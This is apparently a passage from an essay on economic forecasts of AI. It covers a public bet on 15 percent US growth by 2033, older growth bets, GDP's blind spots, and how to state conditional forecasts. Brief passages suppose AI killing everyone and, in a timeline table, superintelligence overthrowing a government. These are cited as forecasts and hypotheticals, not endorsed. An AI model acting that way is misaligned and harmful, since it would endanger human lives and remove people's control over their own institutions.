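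Coey also complains that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the economists' models. A growth economist would have recognised the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. That is fair, although a model doesn't have to be new to describe bottlenecks correctly.

More argument may not do much to settle the disagreement. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI. Moll and Imas fit this explanation, since they accept the leap in capabilities that technologists predict but expect much less growth from it.

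### The terms of the bet

Moll proposed the bet in a post on X on 14 August 2026, and the parties settled the terms within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. Ho therefore put up five-sixths of the sceptics' total stake.

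The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the last one of 2033:

real GDP per person ≥ 1.15 × highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier

Both sides use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly series for real GDP per person. Without a named series, they could disagree in 2034 about how to adjust for inflation, or judge growth by their own impressions. Dividing by population keeps a surge in immigration from being counted as AI-driven growth.

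Moll added the comparison with the earlier peak so that recovery from a slump wouldn't count as fast growth. If a pandemic cut output per person from 100 to 85 and it recovered to 100 a year later, growth that year would be 17.6 percent, but the gain under Moll's rule would be zero. The peak has to be at least a year old because the rule would otherwise be too strict. If each quarter had to beat the one just before it by 15 percent, the economy would have to grow 75 percent in a year to qualify. The rule works against the fast-growth side if AI causes a crash and then a boom. If output fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 108, it would have grown 20 percent in the boom but would be only 8 percent above the earlier peak.

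A single strong quarter doesn't count either. News reports usually give quarterly growth as an annual rate, so a headline of 15 percent may mean that output rose 3.6 percent in three months. But one year of 15 percent growth is enough, and if the 2030 data qualify, the sceptics pay in 2030.

MacAskill added the clause that only human beings count as population. If statisticians counted 100 million AI agents as US residents, GDP per person would immediately drop by more than a fifth, and even an enormous boom might not meet the bet's growth threshold.

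The first release that shows a qualifying quarter settles the bet, even if the figure is later revised. But if the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate of that quarter. This margin looks generous, since the Bureau's recent 0.9-point revision to annualised growth changed the level of GDP by only about 0.2 percent. If the Bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides the bet.

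Indexing the stakes to consumer prices keeps inflation from eroding them over seven years. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the parties don't have to lock it up, but they rely on one another's reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

The bet covers a much narrower claim than the one Moll and Imas make in their essay. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, mentions that the investment manager ARK Invest considers 7 percent growth plausible. If growth reached 7 percent, Moll's baseline would be too low, but he would still win the bet. He would win even with steady growth of 12 percent, which he and Imas call extremely unlikely. The deadline matters as much as the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu are convinced that explosive growth will come, but Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, gives their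 timelines as 2045 or later, so a win for Moll in 2034 would be no evidence against their view.

### What odds of 4 to 1 reveal

The fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4. If a dollar is worth the same to them whatever happens, the bet is worth taking when they think the chance of winning is above:

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 percent

The bet is worth taking for sceptics if they think the chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 is below 20 percent. Moll's document calls this threshold the "implied probability", which readers could easily mistake for a shared estimate. MacAskill's own estimate could be 25 or 80 percent, and Moll's could be 15 or 0.1 percent.

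If money is worth less in a boom, the break-even chance rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 4*m*), where *m* is the value of a dollar after explosive growth divided by its value otherwise.

| Value of a dollar in a boom (*m*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.87 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If γ, the measure from the section on interest rates, is 1, a person whose spending rises by 15 percent values an extra dollar about 0.87 times as much as before. For most people, then, one qualifying year would barely change how likely the boom must be for the bet to make sense. Someone with a lot of AI shares might be ten times richer in the same boom, and would need to be 71 percent sure of it before taking this bet made sense. The table applies to the sceptics as well. If a dollar would be worth half as much to Ho in a boom, Ho could think the chance was 30 percent and still be right to bet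 against it. MacAskill's winnings go to charity, so their value depends on how much good a donation would do at that point. It could do a great deal if the dangers of AI were growing, or very little if the field already had more money than it could use.

A catastrophe works in the opposite direction. If AI killed everyone in 2031, the sceptics would technically have won, but nobody would collect. If someone gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance, explosive growth 16 percent and an ordinary economy 64 percent, then explosive growth has a 20 percent chance (16 ÷ 80) provided there is no catastrophe. This person therefore breaks even on the bet while believing that the overall chance of explosive growth is only 16 percent. This correction is largest for people who, like MacAskill, worry about AI risk.

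People also bet to draw attention to a view, and $10,000 is cheap publicity. The economist Alex Tabarrok has called a bet "a tax on bullshit", but he considers this disagreement genuine and sides with Moll in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026).

### The earlier bets

Three older bets have longer deadlines and are based on world output. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan, describes two that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with Caplan. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of the third, which he made with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

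| Bet | The believer in big changes wins if | Deadline | Believer's stake against sceptic's | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen with Moll and Ho | US real GDP per person is 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000, indexed to prices | 20% |
| Barnett with Sanders | World output or world energy use is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in a share fund | 20% |
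| Barnett with Caplan | World output is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in S&P 500 shares | 20% |
| Karnofsky with Caplan | World output is at least 4 times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000, indexed to prices | 17% |

Moll's bet protects the winner only against inflation, whereas Barnett's bets pay the later value of shares bought in July 2023. Caplan explains that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043. If share prices rise in step with incomes, the bigger payout makes up for each dollar being worth less to the winner, and the break-even chance stays near 20 percent.

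Barnett makes the familiar argument that an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one. Caplan replies that bottlenecks, especially political ones, would limit growth, and asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But the bet requires output to grow by only 30 percent. Permits are still a serious obstacle to that, though much less of one than to the doubling Caplan ridicules.

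Karnofsky's test measures the level of output, and it can give a different result from Barnett's. Output quadruples in 20 years if growth averages 7.2 percent a year, so Karnofsky would win and Barnett would lose with steady growth of 7.5 percent. With 19 years of 3 percent growth and one year of 31 percent, Barnett would win but Karnofsky would lose, because the world would be only 2.3 times as rich. Karnofsky also wins if output halves, so the bet covers disasters too, provided someone survives to pay.

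### Gains that GDP can miss

Sanders agreed to count energy use as well as output. Energy is a physical quantity, so measuring it doesn't depend on how statisticians adjust for prices, and its use would rise if data centres and robots were spreading rapidly. Energy use would not reflect a boom that consisted mainly of better software and medicine.

Karnofsky and Caplan went further and agreed to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build large amounts of things in outer space, which no person makes, sells or buys. Official statistics might leave that out, but Caplan has promised to count it. Caplan makes that judgement himself, and he would lose $5,000 by ruling for Karnofsky.

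Output of that kind would make nobody on Earth richer, and AI could also make people much better off while adding little to GDP. GDP counts a medicine at the price people pay for it. If AI discovered a drug as valuable as insulin is to a diabetic, and a factory sold it for a few dollars, the statistics would record a few dollars. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell thinks economists could in principle correct for missing items such as health and free services. Trammell sees a deeper problem, which is that real GDP measures prosperity well only if everyone has the same tastes and spends income in the same proportions however rich they become.

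GDP still works for comparing countries today, or one country with its own past, but Trammell claims it works badly for comparing possible futures. AI could cure cancer and dementia with cheap drugs while GDP grows 2.5 percent a year, or it could mostly make cars and gadgets cheaper while GDP grows 6 percent. Most people would choose the first future. Trammell writes that if someone phoned from 2046 to say which of two futures had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

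Moll could win MacAskill's $10,000 even if AI greatly improved the world, because GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits, as Moll and Imas accept. Replying to Bavarian, Marginal Revolution pointed out that electricity, cars and consumer goods transformed daily life in the fifty years after 1870, apparently without extreme growth or productivity figures.

Some uses of AI may add nothing to either measure. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* gives the example of two opposing law firms that both use language models to analyse every possible precedent. Each has to do it because the other does, and their clients are no better off.

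MacAskill's side could also win before households saw much benefit. Investment counts towards GDP, so about $4 trillion of extra building and equipment made in the US in one year would raise growth from an ordinary 2 percent to 15 percent. That is several times what the five biggest data-centre builders plan to spend worldwide in 2027, but well below the yearly investment that Anthropic's extreme scenario implies.

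## How the forecasts compare, and how to state one

The bet between Moll and MacAskill specifies a data series, a threshold and a deadline, so it should be clear who has won. Most published forecasts are harder to check. They are also hard to compare, because they measure different things over different periods. The table below puts the bet and the forecasts covered so far on one rough scale, total growth per year. Where forecasters published only the extra growth from AI, the table adds it to a baseline of 2 percent growth without AI.

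| Forecast | What AI is assumed to do, and by when | Share of use | What the forecast covers | Growth per year | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | What 2023 assistants could do, no new ability | 4.6% of tasks | US productivity over ten years | 2.1% | None |
| Goldman Sachs | A quarter of US work, no date | Half of firms at the start | US output per hour over the next ten years | 3.5% | None |
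| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all work, this century | Nearly all work | World output by 2100 | Over 30% | 60% and 33–66% given such AI; Davidson about 30% overall |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines improve at their past pace, or as fast as computers have | Rises every year | US income per person in 2050 (slow) or 2040 (fast) | 2.3% or 13% | None |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other research, no date | Research only | Technology over the next six years | Keeps rising | None |
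| Korinek and Suh | Every task, within 20 years or 5 | All tasks | Output after full automation | 18% | Over 10% for each scenario |
| Restrepo | All valuable work at some finite cost, no date | All work that growth depends on | Long-run wages | No forecast | None |
| Anthropic | Affects 20, 30 or 50% of tasks by 2030 | 4, 12 or 30% of tasks | US GDP in the year to January 2030 | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% | None |
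| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | Most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030 | 24% of work hours in 2030 | US GDP in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 | 3.3% and 3.5% | 14% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.7 times as productive by 2027, then 0, 1 or 2 more jumps by 2030 | 8, 19 or 39% of output | US GDP, 2024–2030 | 2.8, 4.6 or 8.8% | 25, 50 and 25% |
| Moll and MacAskill's bet | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | US output per person in any year to 2033 | 15% or more | None (break-even 20%) |

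Forecasts that assume more capable AI do not always predict faster growth. The economists' rapid scenario includes robots that can do the plumbing in any home, and its growth rate is 3.3 percent. Anthropic's extreme scenario leaves out physical work altogether, yet its growth rate is 15.4 percent, nearly five times as high. Much of that gap comes from the choice of period, because the 15.4 percent is for a single year of unusually fast growth. If US GDP is 32.4 percent above its no-AI path at the start of 2030, growth averages about 7.9 percent over 2025–2029, the period the economists had in mind, which is still more than twice their rate. The two forecasts assume fairly similar amounts of AI use, so the rest of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much each use is worth and how fast firms add capital.

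### Fourteen more numbers and three questions

Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, with extra growth ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. If we take the midpoint of each forecast given as a range, the median is about 0.7 points and the mean about 4.2. Neither is a consensus, because twelve of the forecasts are below 3 points and the other two are 18 and 30. Those two, from Korinek and Suh and from Epoch AI's GATE model, are total growth rates, so the extra growth they imply is a few points lower.

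The low forecasts are not fully independent, because they share assumptions and methods. Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to add about 1 percent to European productivity over five years. They assume that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, that firms will automate 23 percent of those, and that doing so will save 27 percent of labour costs. These inputs are almost the same as Acemoglu's. A European Central Bank paper that estimates a gain of about 0.3 points a year also uses Acemoglu's framework, as do Aghion and Bunel in one of their two methods. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and only 3.7 percent by 2075, uses the same 23 percent figure. That figure comes from the study of computer vision, so if it is wrong for language models, several forecasts share the same error.

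*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk 2026) traces the spread in forecasts to three questions. The first is whether AI, as it improves, will learn to do tasks without a clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough. Acemoglu assumes it won't in the next decade. The second is whether licensing, liability and regulation will keep firms from using AI that works. The third is whether AI can do research, which would make the number of researchers grow with computing power instead of population.

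Shenk proposes a test for each question. The first is about pay. If copywriters earn less while the pay of nurses and teachers holds up, Acemoglu is right. This test is weaker than it looks, because pay outside cognitive work also rises by a third in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where GDP growth reaches 15 percent. Well-paid electricians would therefore fit either view. The second test, whether AI use spreads into health care or stalls there, is better. For the third, Shenk suggests tracking patents per research dollar and the success rate of clinical trials. In May 2026 Shenk judged that the sceptics were ahead on all three. AI has since solved many famous problems in mathematics, which weakens their case on the third question, though mathematical research doesn't depend on clinical trials.

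How quickly investors supply capital is a fourth assumption that matters about as much. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the same AI raises GDP by 21, 32 or 43 percent depending only on this assumption.

Shenk gets a "25-fold" gap between Acemoglu and Korinek by dividing 18 percent a year by 0.71 percent a decade. On the same time scale, the gap is about 250-fold. His quadrillion-dollar figure seems to be a ten-year total. If US GDP starts at $31 trillion in 2026, growth of 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent adds about $980 trillion over 2026–2035, but only about $290 trillion in 2035.

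O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, offer a simpler explanation: AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. That accounts for the gap between Acemoglu and Epoch AI, but it doesn't explain why the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 3.5 percent growth even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

### When human-level AI might arrive

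How much the growth figures matter depends on how likely the AI is. Forecast arrival dates have moved much earlier. The median AI researcher in Grace's 2022 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey the median was 2047. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the US research organisation RAND, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

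Several people shortened their forecasts again in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a more alarming forecast from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more cautious than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

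| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Economists, 2025–2026 | The rapid scenario | 14% by the end of 2030 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | A "general AI system", by the site's criteria | Median 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
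| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

The first two rows come from the same survey, but their median dates are 69 years apart because one question was about what machines could do and the other was about the full automation of human labour. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists six things people can mean by "timelines", from the time until AI has some particular ability to the time until everyone is dead.

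Erdil's 20 percent is a rough figure. It is Patel's summary, and in the conversation Erdil gave 10 to 20 percent over three years to one route, a feedback loop in software alone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's earlier median for US growth above 5 percent as 2055 to 2060. Full automation is presumably a harder milestone, so a median of 2040 for it suggests that Erdil's timeline has also shortened by at least 15 years.

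The forecasts from Christiano and from Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If someone sees a 50 percent chance of such AI by a given date without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date, their overall probability for that date is 35 percent.

Naam disputes the new evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the popular forecasts imply.

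### Rewriting "AGI could raise growth to 30 percent a year"

A forecast of this kind needs seven parts:

1. a condition that someone can judge, covering ability, cost, reliability and a date
2. a named data series
3. a horizon that starts when the condition is met
4. a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile
5. the probability of the condition
6. a list of what the forecast leaves out
7. the evidence that would change it

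Dana, an invented forecaster, believes something like the sentence in the heading and wants to state it properly. All of Dana's numbers are also invented.

The first problem is that "AGI" has several definitions. By those quoted at the start, AGI arrived in 2023, arrived in 2026 or has a median date of 2047. The deadline for a forecast of 30 percent growth within ten years of AGI would therefore be 2033, 2036 or 2057. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does much better. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, though someone still has to judge when AI meets that standard, and gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

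Dana takes the 90 percent figure and defines a test for it. A named panel draws 500 tasks at random, including physical ones, from O*NET, the US government's occupational database. AI passes a task if employers who don't know who did the work rate it at least as highly as an experienced worker's, the AI makes serious mistakes no more often, and it costs no more, including supervision. With 500 tasks, the panel's estimate of the share AI can do would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The deadline is the end of 2032.

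Growth would be easier to judge. The Epoch podcast uses US growth above 5 percent, which anyone can look up. But a forecaster can't use that as the condition for a growth forecast, because that would assume the answer. Growth also passed 5 percent in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

"Raise growth" also needs replacing, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Dana instead forecasts total growth in US real GDP, as published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

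The horizon should run from the date the panel finds that AI has passed. If Dana forecast growth for 2031–2035 and AI passed in December 2032, only three of the five years would come afterwards. Dana chooses average growth over the ten years after the finding. Even ten years may be too short, because Astral Codex Ten gives only a 50 percent chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 percent of them. Averaging also makes a threshold of 30 percent growth harder to meet. Ten years at that rate would make the economy 14 times as large, while Erdil and Besiroglu's test requires only one such year.

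"Could" is compatible with a probability of 3 percent or 60 percent. Dana replaces it with a 10th percentile of 2 percent growth, a median of 5 percent and a 90th percentile of 18 percent, plus a 3 percent chance of 30 percent or more. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* charts a published forecast that also gives percentiles. The surveyed economists forecast that if AI progress is rapid, 55 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, with a 10th percentile of 45.5 percent and a 90th of 61.0 percent.

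Stating the range also keeps readers from confusing the median with the mean. With a 90 percent chance of 2.5 percent annual growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent, the median is 2.5 percent and the mean is 3.75 percent. The gap widens over ten years. The economy becomes 1.28 times as large in the first case and 4.05 times as large in the second, for an average of 1.56 times, or steady growth of 4.5 percent a year. The 2.5, 3.75 and 4.5 percent figures are all correct, and a newspaper could call any of them "expected growth".

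Dana also has to allow for the model being wrong. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they concluded from METR's report that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. If they had put only 80 percent trust in the model, and 20 percent in some unknown alternative in which the speed-up had a 30 percent chance, their probability for the speed-up would have been 9 percent (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30). After the event, their trust in the model would have fallen from 80 to 35 percent. Their new forecast depends heavily on one report, and METR's own range for the speed of progress was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so they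 could be surprised again.

GATE is another example. Cunningham quotes Erdil, one of its builders, as saying that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model produces such rates with some reasonable inputs. In GATE, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, while the five largest builders of data centres spent $381 billion. Either investors made an enormous mistake or the model leaves out something important, such as how hard it is to build that fast.

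The next step is to multiply by the probability of the condition, which Dana puts at 40 percent. The chance of the original claim coming true is then at most 0.40 × 0.03, or 1.2 percent. People skip this step most often, and the resulting error can be large. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, US GDP reaches $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion at the economists' unconditional growth rate. A budget office that treated the first figure as the forecast would overestimate federal revenue by about $1.9 trillion a year, if revenue stays near 17 percent of GDP. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* avoids this mistake by describing the rapid scenario before giving its 3.3 percent figure.

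Dana's growth figures leave out a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, and Dana gives that a separate 5 percent chance if the condition is met. They also don't cover wages, or benefits that GDP misses. Finally, Dana states what would change the forecast. If business investment has not risen as a share of GDP within three years of the panel's finding, the median falls to 3.5 percent, because machines can't take over the economy until someone builds them. If AI does a quarter of US working hours by then, it rises to 8 percent. The result is longer than the original:

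> There is a 40 percent chance that a named panel will find by the end of 2032 that AI can do at least 90 percent of a fixed sample of US work tasks, including physical ones, as well, as reliably and as cheaply as experienced workers. If the panel finds this, US real GDP will grow by about 5 percent a year over the following ten years (10th percentile 2 percent, 90th percentile 18 percent), with a 3 percent chance of growth of 30 percent or more a year. These growth figures assume no catastrophe, which has a 5 percent chance if the panel makes this finding.

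If an editor has room for only one line, it should be "Forecaster sees 1 percent chance of human-level AI by 2032 followed by a decade of 30 percent growth."

### Scenarios without probabilities

Many careful people would stop before giving the 40 percent figure. The best-known example is a chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It shows US GDP per person growing at about 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2024, followed by four scenarios to 2050. One continues the trend, one adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, one rises steeply in a "benign" singularity, and one falls to zero as humanity dies out.

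Wynne and Derr write that there is little evidence to justify putting much weight on the two extreme lines, but they don't quantify "much". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that the median AI researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A reader can't tell whether Wynne and Derr would consider that far too high or about right. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that no model produced either line. Their shape is also arbitrary. GDP per person would be undefined after extinction because there would be no people to divide by, so extinction needs its own probability instead of a place on the growth chart.

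The choice of lines is also misleading. The modest line's 0.3 points is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that goes up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Moneywise calculates that this line is worth about $2,900 per person in 2050. By the same arithmetic, 1.5 points would be worth about $15,000, and no line on the chart is close to that. Moneywise also quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who would have liked a scenario in which AI turns out to be "a damp squib". Readers naturally take the lines on a chart as the realistic possibilities, so the choice of lines influences what they believe even when the chart gives no probabilities.

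There is still a good case for leaving out probabilities. The RAND review, which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, points out that nobody has a record of correct predictions about AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus have done well on short-term, well-defined questions, but that is weak evidence that they can predict an unprecedented event. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Researchers' median date also moves by 69 years depending on how the question is worded, so a figure like Dana's 40 percent looks more precise than it is. Shapira's *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* links to an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy".

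The RAND review recommends treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. They prepare for it because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing how likely it is. People planning for AGI should set triggers in advance for revisiting their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A probability may also not help a decision-maker who wants to know whether a policy would change it.

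This is sensible advice for deciding what to think about, but a government can't prepare fully for everything, and how much it spends on each scenario implies a view of how likely that scenario is. Shenk argues that every budget is already a bet on one of these futures. Someone who distrusts probabilities can still forecast what would happen under certain conditions, as Anthropic did, and leave readers to judge how likely those conditions are.

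Another way to handle the disagreement is to start from the decision. Suppose a system for paying income support quickly would cost a government $10 billion now and save $100 billion if AI displaced office workers within a few years. The system is worth building if the chance of that is above 10 percent. The economists' 14 percent for the rapid scenario is above this threshold, and so is every probability Lifland and colleagues consider plausible, so the government doesn't need to settle who is right. If the system cost $30 billion, the threshold would be 30 percent, which is above the economists' figure but below Lifland and colleagues' range, and the government would have to decide whose probability to believe.
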